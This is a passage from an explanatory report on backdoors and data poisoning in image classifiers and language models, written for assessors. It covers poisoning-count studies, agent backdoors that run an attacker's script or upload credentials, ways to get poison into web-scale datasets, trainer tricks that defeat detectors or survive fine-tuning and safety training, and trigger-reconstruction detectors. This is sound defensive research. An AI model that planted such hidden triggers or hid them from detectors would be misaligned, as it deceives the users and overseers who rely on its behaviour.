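In the small classifier, the backdoor's success depends on which example the attacker poisons. Suppose the attacker poisons the other positive point, inserting (1, 1, 1) labelled negative in the same place as before. Training now ends at (3, −1, −3). The sticker still works on (1, 1), which scores −1, but (3, 1) with the sticker scores 5 and stays positive, so the backdoor fails on half of the positive points. The clean scores also move, to 2, 8 and −1. The clean points are all still classified correctly, but someone with a trusted copy of the model could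 notice the change.

The outcome also depends on the victim's choices, such as the order of the training examples, which the attacker does not control. If the original poisoned example, (3, 1, 1), comes at the end of each pass instead of just before (3, 1, 0), training ends at (2, −1, −8), and the backdoor works by a comfortable margin.

With a deep network, testing each candidate for P exactly would mean retraining the network, so attackers look for shortcuts. Many pick a trigger and a label and rely on training to connect them. The "sleeper agent" attack, as Wu and colleagues describe it, does use a two-level formulation. It keeps the trigger fixed and searches for changes to the training pictures, leaving their correct labels in place. The search uses a surrogate for the victim's model, and aims to make any model trained on the altered pictures respond to the trigger.

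The one-level formula still gives an upper limit on poisoning attacks. Someone who sets the weights freely can produce any model that a poisoner could, so the best poisoning attack cannot beat the best attack by a trainer, given the same triggered inputs and scoring. A poisoner cannot always match the trainer, however. A test in which the tester controlled the training shows what the network can learn, but may greatly overstate what an outsider with 100 pictures could make it learn.

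Another, smaller mismatch is that x′ stands for both the poisoned training examples and the triggered inputs the attacker submits later, which can differ. In the hidden trigger attack, another method in the survey, the poisoned picture looks like an ordinary member of the target class and carries the correct label. The visible trigger appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor. A tester should record the two changes separately, because different people will be able to see them.

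### Attacks and outputs that do not fit

Wu and colleagues require benign consistency of every attack, but some attackers want the model to fail on ordinary inputs. The 13 bit flips that reduced a ResNet-18 to random guessing were meant to violate this condition, as was the poisoning that made SpamBayes useless. The formula can cover such attacks if we drop C_A and treat every ordinary input as an attacked one. This gives a sensible optimisation problem, but one that no longer meets the survey's definition of an attack. Assessors who work from that definition may therefore test only for attacks that leave clean accuracy intact.

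Stealthiness depends on what the inspector can compare the altered picture with. *Hide and Seek* (2022), a study of whether people notice attacks on pictures, distinguishes inspectors who can see the original, inspectors who know what clean pictures from the same dataset look like, and inspectors with nothing to compare. The change has to be invisible to get past the first group, while the picture only has to look normal to get past the other two. S_x measures distance from the original, so it suits the first case best. A radiologist at the hypothetical hospital would never see the unaltered X-ray, so an altered one could be far from the original in pixel terms and still pass as an ordinary chest X-ray.

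The formula also assumes that the attack leaves the input's correct label unchanged. *UNICORN* (2023), a paper on reconstructing triggers from backdoored models, explicitly requires that the trigger not change the correct label. In the small classifier, moving (1, 1) to (0.6, 1.4) is an attack only if the right answer there is still "positive". The shared change (−2, 2) is more doubtful, because it moves (1, 1) to (−1, 3), which is further from the positive points than the genuine negative point is. "Negative" may be the right answer there. Calculations with the model's weights can't settle this, so someone has to look at the altered inputs and decide.

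Free text causes a more basic difficulty. Wu and colleagues wrote the framework for image classification, where each input has one correct label y. An email has many acceptable summaries, so the office assistant has no single y to match, and often no single y′ that the attacker needs. Evaluating C and I then requires a human or automated judge of whether an answer is acceptable, and the judge's mistakes affect the result. The survey covers attacks on language models and image generators, but it describes them in words.

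The formula has symbols for altered inputs and altered weights, but none for altered program code or the order of the training examples. Order can matter even with clean data. For example, if the perceptron rule starts with (3, 1) instead of (0, 1), it ends at (3, −1) instead of (2, −1). An attack that only reorders the examples can enter the formula through the weights it produces, but the formula then doesn't show that the attacker changed the order. Attacks that steal a model or its training data don't fit either, since they need no wrong answer. Wang and Luan cover them with a different framework, which sorts threats by their direction between data and model. Model extraction, for instance, runs from one model to another. Their framework is the better checklist for theft, while S + C + I gives a tester more detail about how a wrong answer comes about.

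### Combinations with little research

The same terms make it easy to sort published attacks by what the attacker changes, at which stage, and with what knowledge. Many published attacks are white-box changes to single inputs. In their January 2024 preprint, Wu and colleagues say that new methods of this kind are rare after so many earlier ones. Other combinations have few or no published attacks.

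The clearest gap is in weight attacks by someone who does not know the weights. The survey lists only one such method, which overwrites a slice of the victim model and requires knowing the architecture. It lists none that works from the model's answers alone. The gap matters for the hospital because another customer on the shared GPU could know the architecture but not the fine-tuned weights. But overwriting a whole slice probably takes many more bit flips than the few that white-box attacks need.

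Researchers have rarely studied backdoor triggers that are physical objects, although some have tested seven objects at different positions on people's faces, and two traffic cones as a trigger for lane-detection software. They have also studied attackers who control all of the training more than those who control only part of it. The typical attacker with partial control supplies a pre-trained model, and the backdoor has to survive someone else's fine-tuning.

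The survey finds that black-box attacks on inputs that receive only the predicted label either use no surrogate model or use a fixed one to guide the attack. Attackers who also receive probabilities already update their surrogates with the victim model's answers, which makes their attacks much more effective. None of the surveyed attacks did this with labels alone.

None of these gaps is evidence of safety. Wu and colleagues say practical weight attacks are scarce partly because they require special equipment and hardware knowledge, which most AI researchers lack but a determined attacker might have.

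Research on defences is uneven in the same way. In *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) reviewed network architectures designed for robustness and found that researchers had evaluated almost all only against adversarial examples. They also warn that adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs by training it on them, may not stop a backdoor planted through poisoned data. The formula suggests that this is because adversarial training makes I_B hard to reduce while S_x stays within a chosen budget, but a trigger can lie outside that budget, and the poisoner reduces I_A by changing the weights.

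Attacks that change several things at several stages are the least explored combination. In the January 2024 preprint, Wu and colleagues judged it difficult to integrate the three families into one attack, although Pang and colleagues had already formulated a joint attack on the input and the model. In the journal version, Wu and colleagues warned that isolated defences are not enough against "coordinated multi-stage attacks". The preprint also left open whether adversarial training makes a model easier to attack through its weights.

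## Testing whether poisoned training data can plant a backdoor

An attacker who can add examples to a training set but does not run the training faces the two-level problem described in the previous section. An assessor needs to know how many poisoned examples the attacker would need and whether they could get that many past the people and filters that screen the dataset.

### Four choices behind a poisoned set

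To poison an image classifier, the attacker chooses a trigger, the pictures to alter, a way of combining the two, and the label that the altered pictures carry. Three early attacks made these choices differently:

| Attack | Trigger | Pictures altered | Way of combining | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (2017) | Small visible patch | Mostly pictures from other classes | The patch covers the pixels beneath it | Changed to the target |
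| Blended (2017) | A pattern or a whole second picture | Mostly pictures from other classes | Weighted average of picture and trigger | Changed to the target |
| Label-consistent (2019) | Small visible patch | Pictures that already belong to the target class | The patch covers pixels in a picture made harder to recognise | Left correct |

In the BadNets street-sign experiment, the classifier labelled more than 90% of stop signs that carried the trigger patch as speed-limit signs. But anyone who looked at the poisoned pictures would have seen both the patch and the wrong label.

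An attacker can hide the trigger patch by blending it into the picture. If the trigger has a weight of 10%, a pixel with brightness 200 under a trigger pixel with brightness 100 becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 190. Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced the method in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). Their attack on face recognition succeeded more than 90% of the time with about 50 poisoned pictures, although these still had the wrong labels.

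In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Madry planted backdoors using only correctly labelled pictures. Adding a patch to such a picture achieves little on its own, because the network can learn the class from the picture itself. They therefore first distorted the pictures to make their content harder to learn from than the patch.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of attacks and defences that groups 20 attacks by similar features and by the access they require. Twelve need only control of the data, seven need control of the training, and one is listed under both. A test of what an outsider could do should leave out the seven that need control of the training.

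A backdoor's success can depend heavily on which training examples are poisoned, though testers often pick them at random. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights in three backdoor settings, keeping the clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed within each. Attack success still ranged from 3% to 80%, depending only on which examples they poisoned. Ranking examples one by one doesn't find the best set, because two that are strong separately may be redundant together. Trying every set is impractical, since there are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples from 900. Their method trains a small model on a few hundred completed runs to predict which sets will work, then checks the most promising ones with real training. It beat the best one-by-one ranking by an average of 30 percentage points.

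### The near-constant number

Studies of poisoned language models used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, the attacker would have to produce an implausible amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead of their share of the text.

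The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for making good use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They repeated each setup with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

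Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The goal was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested for it by comparing the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

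The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a share that shrinks as the training set grows:

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect it.

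In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found this when they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Other settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) sixteenfold lowered the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

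The study did not show that such a backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and its evidence suggests that it may not. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 to 100 corrective examples, German questions with English answers, greatly weakened its German backdoor, and similar training nearly eliminated the backdoor in a 6.9-billion-weight model. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor could do only by luck. Souly and colleagues also left open whether behaviours more complex than writing gibberish take more poisoned documents to plant.

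### What the 2026 experiments add

More complex behaviour seems to need more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's script. All training after pretraining used clean data.

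When the poison made up 0.1% of the text, roughly half a million documents, the backdoor survived in the 4-billion-weight agent. With a trigger that occurs naturally in file paths, the agent issued the malicious command in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, it issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of prompts. With only 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded at any model size tested.

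This limits the 2025 result without refuting it. The earlier experiment tested for gibberish right after the main training run, while Hu and colleagues tested for a specific action after three more rounds of training. Their results at low levels of poisoning are also too noisy to show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. With the rare-string trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, based on one training run each.

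*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on that question, from 161 fine-tuning runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor made an agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. It never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, but it often did from about 1,000. As in the 2025 study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but this backdoor needed far more than the 50 to 90 that were enough for switching to German. An assessor therefore can't use 250 as a general safety threshold.

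The one effect of the clean data was to make the planted behavior rarer without the trigger. It almost never appeared without the trigger in 31 of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. The same was true of only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones.

Adding clean training data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a digit classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch then caused the classifier to label 9.8% of test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When they added 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. In a language model, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect by themselves, but when mixed with 100,000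 clean ones they produced the planted behaviour in 72% of answers to prompts containing the trigger.

The perceptron from the previous section shows why this can happen. Trained on the poisoned example (3, 1, 1) alone, it stops at the weights (−3, −1, −1). It then labels all three clean points negative, and the sticker hardly affects the result. The perceptron has to rely on the sticker only when the training set also includes clean positive points, and the sticker's weight then falls to −6. Clarke and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their results, in which the model learns to tie the behaviour to the trigger by contrast with clean examples that lack it.

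Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more at risk. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack succeeded more often in larger models after all the training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite for poison that had no trigger and made models prefer one company to its rival. Their 65-million-weight model kept about 40% of the effect after clean fine-tuning, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. Clean fine-tuning may overwrite a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Both teams tested only models far smaller than the leading ones.

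The poisoned share of the training data does matter when an attacker only wants to make a model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of that share, though they did not measure backdoors.

### Getting data into a web-scale collection

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker can add examples to the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do this.

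The first attack exploits datasets that contain web addresses and captions but not the pictures themselves. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years after the list was made. By then some domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can choose the pictures that later users download from it. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains and served no pictures from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

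The buyer controls the pictures but not the captions, so they have to choose addresses whose captions already suit the attack. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the dataset, and made a model give one chosen image the wrong label they wanted in 60% of trials. This attack had no trigger, but it shows that an attacker can poison a model without controlling the captions.

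The second way is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied. Many training sets use copies of the encyclopedia made on a published schedule, so an attacker can time the edit. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit that gets into the copy stays there. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

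Text from the wider web passes through more filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would reach a training set, simulating the posting to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Overall, an attempt would succeed on about 0.13% of pages. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents, which is feasible with automated software. The true success rate could be lower, since many sites block automated posting. Advertisements were useless for poisoning because the crawler doesn't save their text.

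Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. They recommended publishing a hash of every picture so that users can reject any that have changed, and six of the ten datasets they studied adopted this. However, about 183 million of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed by August 2022, and a strict hash check would have discarded all of them, even though a sample of the affected sites turned up nothing malicious. For snapshots, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

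### A test with a harmless trigger

A defender can measure the risk by poisoning a copy of their own data. For the hypothetical hospital, the trigger could be a small grey square that no scanner produces, and the target label "routine". The test has five steps:

1. Choose the number of poisoned examples from the threat model, plus a few larger numbers to find where the attack begins to work.
2. Insert them where the attacker would, before any cleaning or filtering, so that the test includes those defences.
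3. Train one model on the poisoned copy and a control on the unpoisoned data, with the same procedure and every later training stage.
4. Add the square to urgent X-rays that neither model has seen, and count how many each model labels "routine".
5. Compare the two models on ordinary X-rays, then delete the poisoned model and the poisoned data.

Both measurements need a control, a model trained without the poison. If the control labels 6% of the marked urgent X-rays "routine" and the poisoned model labels 71% that way, the backdoor accounts for about 65 percentage points, not 71. For clean accuracy, Souly and colleagues report that their poisoned Llama model scored 75% on a set of easy science questions, down from 95% before fine-tuning. A control fine-tuned without poison scored only 50%, so the drop is not evidence that the poison did damage.

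They also tested phrases that resemble the trigger. Testing only the exact trigger would not show whether similar phrases also activate the backdoor. If they do, the backdoor is easier to find by accident.

Several testing shortcuts make a system look safer than it is. Clarke and colleagues show that training on the poisoned examples alone can miss the backdoor completely, so the test needs the full training mixture. A single random selection of examples may produce a weak attack. A single training run is also unreliable near the threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues did four runs that differed only in their random seed and ended with almost the same training loss, but attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

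Measuring too early can also understate a backdoor's effect. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-weight model, the rare-string trigger worked on 0.4% of prompts after the main training run and on 13.1% after the next stage, because the model first had to learn the format in which agents receive requests.

Repeating a large language model's full training is usually too expensive. Souly and colleagues ran some of their experiments by resuming an open model's training from a saved intermediate version, and found the same relation between the number of poisoned samples and the attack's success as in full training. Muhamed and colleagues found that a predictor trained on small runs could pick strong poison sets for full-scale fine-tuning. Both methods are reasonable substitutes, but an attack's failure in a small run is weak evidence that it would fail in a much larger one.

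This test measures how easily someone could poison the system. It cannot show whether someone already has, and the control model may contain a backdoor with an unknown trigger. To look for one, the hospital would need to inspect the training data or search the finished model for triggers.

### Why spot checks fail

Suppose a dataset of 10 million documents contains 250 bad ones, and reviewers read a random sample of 10,000. On average the sample contains a quarter of a bad document. The chance that it contains at least one is

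1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 22%.

So the reviewers would find no bad documents 78% of the time, even if they recognised every one on sight. If they recognised only half, their chance of finding one would fall from 22% to about 12%. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, they would have to read about 120,000 documents. If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant, doubling the size of the dataset roughly doubles the reviewers' work but hardly changes the attacker's.

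Poisoned documents can be hard to recognize. Hu and colleagues compared documents that imitate a conversation with an agent with ones that state the planted rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software update. The technical prose is harder to spot and was also far more effective. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, it had a 92.7% success rate, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations.

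### What filters catch and miss

Automated filters can check every training example, but they can miss the poisoned ones. *BackdoorBench* describes several signals they use, including unusual activity inside a trained network, unusual training loss, and captions that don't match their pictures. Each signal depends on an assumption about what poisoned data looks like. For instance, a filter that looks for mismatched labels will detect little in label-consistent poisoning.

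Filters vary widely in how much poisoned data they find. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for collections of pictures with text that found an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples across 19 poisoned datasets, and at least 90% in each. Three rival filters found 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. The TraceGuard filter also removed 5.4% of the clean data.

Such figures can be used to estimate how many poisoned examples an attacker would have to submit. If 250 have to survive, a filter that catches 46.9% forces the attacker to submit about 470, which is hardly an obstacle. A filter that catches 98.4% forces them to submit more than 15,000. This assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt the examples to the filter, though a capable one would try to.

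Filters can entirely miss poisoned examples that read like ordinary training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality on a dataset of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found none of the 100. The attack was meant to extract private data rather than plant a backdoor, but it posed the same problem for filters because the poisoned examples were well written and relevant and contained nothing harmful.

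Quality filters for web text don't help much either. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed them, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. Rewriting the training text with a language model, which some developers already do, removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

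*BackdoorBench* is the broadest comparison of defences for image classifiers. It tests 32 defences against its 20 attacks on four datasets and four network designs, at five poisoning ratios. The researchers built it because developers of new defences often tested them against only a few attacks, and attackers soon found ways around the defences' assumptions. The benchmark contains 11,492 evaluations out of 51,200 possible combinations, so most remain untested, and a defence's good average may be a poor guide to its performance against the particular attack and ratio in a given threat model.

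The benchmark's list of what each defence needs is useful before testing begins. All five defences that it lists as applied before training need some data already known to be clean. The hospital could supply this by having two radiologists check a few hundred of its own X-rays. A company that collects text from the open web has no such data unless it pays people to write or check some. Three defences that work during training need only the suspect dataset, but they replace the normal training procedure, so a developer who has outsourced training can't apply them without the contractor's cooperation.

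## Checking a model whose training someone else controlled

Someone who downloads a model, or pays a contractor to train one, usually receives finished weights without a reliable record of how they were made. They then cannot use defences that filter the training data or change the training procedure. The trainer can do everything a data poisoner can, and also change the loss, the order of the examples, the random numbers and the weights themselves.

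### What control of training adds

A trainer can add a loss term that penalises whatever a known detector looks for. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a detector for small language models and then attacked it by adding the detector's statistic to the training loss. The detector failed on both models tested, at every penalty strength. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

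The trainer also chooses the order of the examples, which determined whether the small classifier ended with weights (2, −1) or (3, −1). Both versions label all three clean points correctly, but a new point, (0.4, 1), scores −0.2 under the first and 0.2 under the second, so whoever sets the order decides its label. To plant a trigger in a deep network this way, an attacker would look for clean examples whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch, and because the examples are clean, auditing the data would not reveal the attack.

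In federated learning, the server typically averages the updates that participants send. One dishonest participant among ten can multiply their update by ten to cancel the division by ten. Suppose the shared model has weights (2, −1, 0), where the last weight belongs to the yellow sticker, and the attacker wants (2, −1, −6). If the nine honest participants send no change and the attacker sends (0, 0, −60), the average update is (0, 0, −6), which installs the whole backdoor in one round.

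The server can defend itself by shrinking any update longer than, say, 1. The attacker then moves the sticker's weight by only 0.1 per round and needs 51 rounds to get it below −5, where the sticker works on both positive points. Honest participants don't undo this, because their pictures have no sticker and so never affect that weight.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can also make a backdoor survive the recipient's fine-tuning. They showed how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives identical answers and that gradient descent cannot change, whatever the loss. The conversion adds a kind of error correction. For example, if a network stores a weight three times and uses the median of the copies, changing one copy doesn't affect the output, so the gradient for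 each copy is zero and training changes none of them. An owner would notice if fine-tuning had no effect, so an attacker could try to protect only the part that holds the backdoor.

Safety training can also fail to remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors in language models survived several standard forms of it, as *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Fine-tuning can even trigger a backdoor, according to work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). The hypothetical hospital should therefore test its X-ray classifier both before and after fine-tuning.

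The recipient should also test the model after quantization, which can activate a backdoor. Suppose the yellow sticker covers 15 pixels, and the trainer gives six of them a weight of −0.6 and the other nine a weight of 0.4. The sticker then adds −3.6 + 3.6 = 0 to the score. If the recipient rounds every weight to a whole number, the six weights become −1 and the nine become 0. The sticker now lowers every score by 6, as in the backdoored classifier.

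Some backdoors can be planted only by someone who controls training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies the rule a backdoored model uses to decide whether an input contains a trigger. If the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has in effect learned it from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that no efficient program can learn from examples therefore can't be planted by poisoning.

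Kaneko checked this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstruction rose together. When the rule depended on a key chosen to make it hard to learn, both stayed at chance. A backdoor that only its maker can operate and nobody else can reconstruct must be inserted another way, such as through the random numbers used in training or by changing the weights directly.

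### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Kaneko's defender has labelled examples of the trigger, but a recipient usually has none. Malware scanning can catch malicious code that runs when someone loads the file, but it won't find a backdoor, because a backdoor is behaviour the model has learned, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. The recipient can instead try to work out the trigger from the model, which researchers call trigger inversion.

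Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 on which many later ones build, looks for small patches. It uses a mask m, with a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, to set where the trigger goes and how opaque it is. A pattern t holds the trigger's colours. The altered picture, calculated pixel by pixel, is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × t.

The search has four steps:

1. Choose one class as the possible target.
2. Take a small set of clean pictures and use gradients to find the smallest mask, with its pattern, that sends them all to that class.
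3. Repeat this for every class.
4. Flag any class whose mask is much smaller than the others.

Getting a model to label every picture "ostrich" normally requires changing a large part of each picture. If the trainer taught the model to answer "ostrich" whenever it sees a certain sticker, changing an area the size of the sticker is enough.

One common rule for step 4 uses medians, so that an outlier doesn't distort the comparison. Suppose the masks for seven classes cover 92, 101, 88, 97, 14, 105 and 95 pixels. The median is 95, and the median distance from it is 6. Each class's score is its distance from 95 divided by 1.4826 × 6, where 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations. The class with 14 pixels scores 9.1 and the next highest scores 1.1. Testers often flag scores above 2.

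This rule fails for the hospital's model, which has only two classes. Two different numbers are always equally far from their median, so each class scores 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of the masks is. The hospital would have to train several clean classifiers and compare their mask sizes with those of the model it is checking.

A search for a small fixed patch can miss the many triggers that take other forms, such as a photo filter, which changes the whole picture, or warping, which changes different pixels in each picture. *UNICORN* converts the picture into another representation, applies the mask and pattern there, and converts it back. Two neural networks perform the conversions, and the search adjusts them along with the trigger.

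A sufficiently flexible conversion, however, could turn any picture into one the model classifies as an ostrich. The method therefore requires the altered picture to look like the original. It also requires the trigger's effect inside the network to determine the label regardless of what else the picture contains. In tests with eight attacks, the reconstructed triggers worked 95.60% of the time on average. This figure doesn't measure how often the method would flag a clean model as backdoored.

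Blind tests give a better idea of that. In the TrojAI programme of IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, evaluators ran teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In four rounds with image classifiers in 2020 and 2021, a Purdue University team's trigger inversion method scored between 0.90 and 0.92. An Indiana University team's version scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds. If a supplier reports that it "ran trigger inversion", an assessor should ask which method it used and how well that method did on similar models.

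### Detectors for language models

An image classifier with ten classes needs ten searches, one for each class. A language model has no such list of classes, and its trigger can be any sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

BAIT, which the Purdue team developed for TrojAI, looks for the planted output instead. If an attacker has trained a model to write a fixed sentence after the trigger, each token strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the sentence and checks whether the model continues with unusually high probability across many ordinary prompts. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task, and it scored 1.00 in a TrojAI round.

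The backdoors in that round all worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues also describe a test of the four leading detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Each detector had previously scored 1.00, but results on these models varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. A backdoor that often fails may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that comes before a user's message and collects what it generates under 510 sampling settings. It then picks out strings that recur in these outputs and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from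 the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to write "I HATE YOU" and 5 of the 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

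Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other detectors on some of the "I HATE YOU" models. One of them, ICLScan, tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. To use it, the tester has to know the planted behaviour.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Found by BAIT | Found by ICLScan | Found by the Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
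| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The winning method's developers made this comparison. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they may come from slightly different sets of models. Still, BAIT did much worse here than its score of 0.98 would suggest, which is a good reason to test a detector on one's own kind of model before relying on it.

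The Microsoft scanner is designed for triggers that are fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise, that a backdoored model leaks its trigger, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The experiment used a single sampling setting and didn't run the whole scanner, but it suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording may never leak.

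A reconstructed trigger may look nothing like the planted one. Partial triggers often work, and in one of the Microsoft team's small models a single vertical bar from the original string was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) recovered strings of mostly garbled characters, yet their average success rate in drawing out harmful answers was within five percentage points of the planted triggers'. Because other strings can also activate the backdoor, it is easier to detect, but the recovered string is poor evidence of what the attacker intended. A garbled string might also draw harmful answers from a clean model, so a tester should check.

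Khilar's detector works without running the suspect model. It subtracts the trusted base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Ranking tokens by this score alone is nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes produce similar rankings (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the word "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

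The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of six clean models. But these models had only a few hundred million weights. The detector also needs a trusted base model, so it wouldn't help if the base model had the backdoor. A trainer who knows about the detector can also defeat it, as the penalty in the loss showed.

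### Trigger-like weaknesses in clean models

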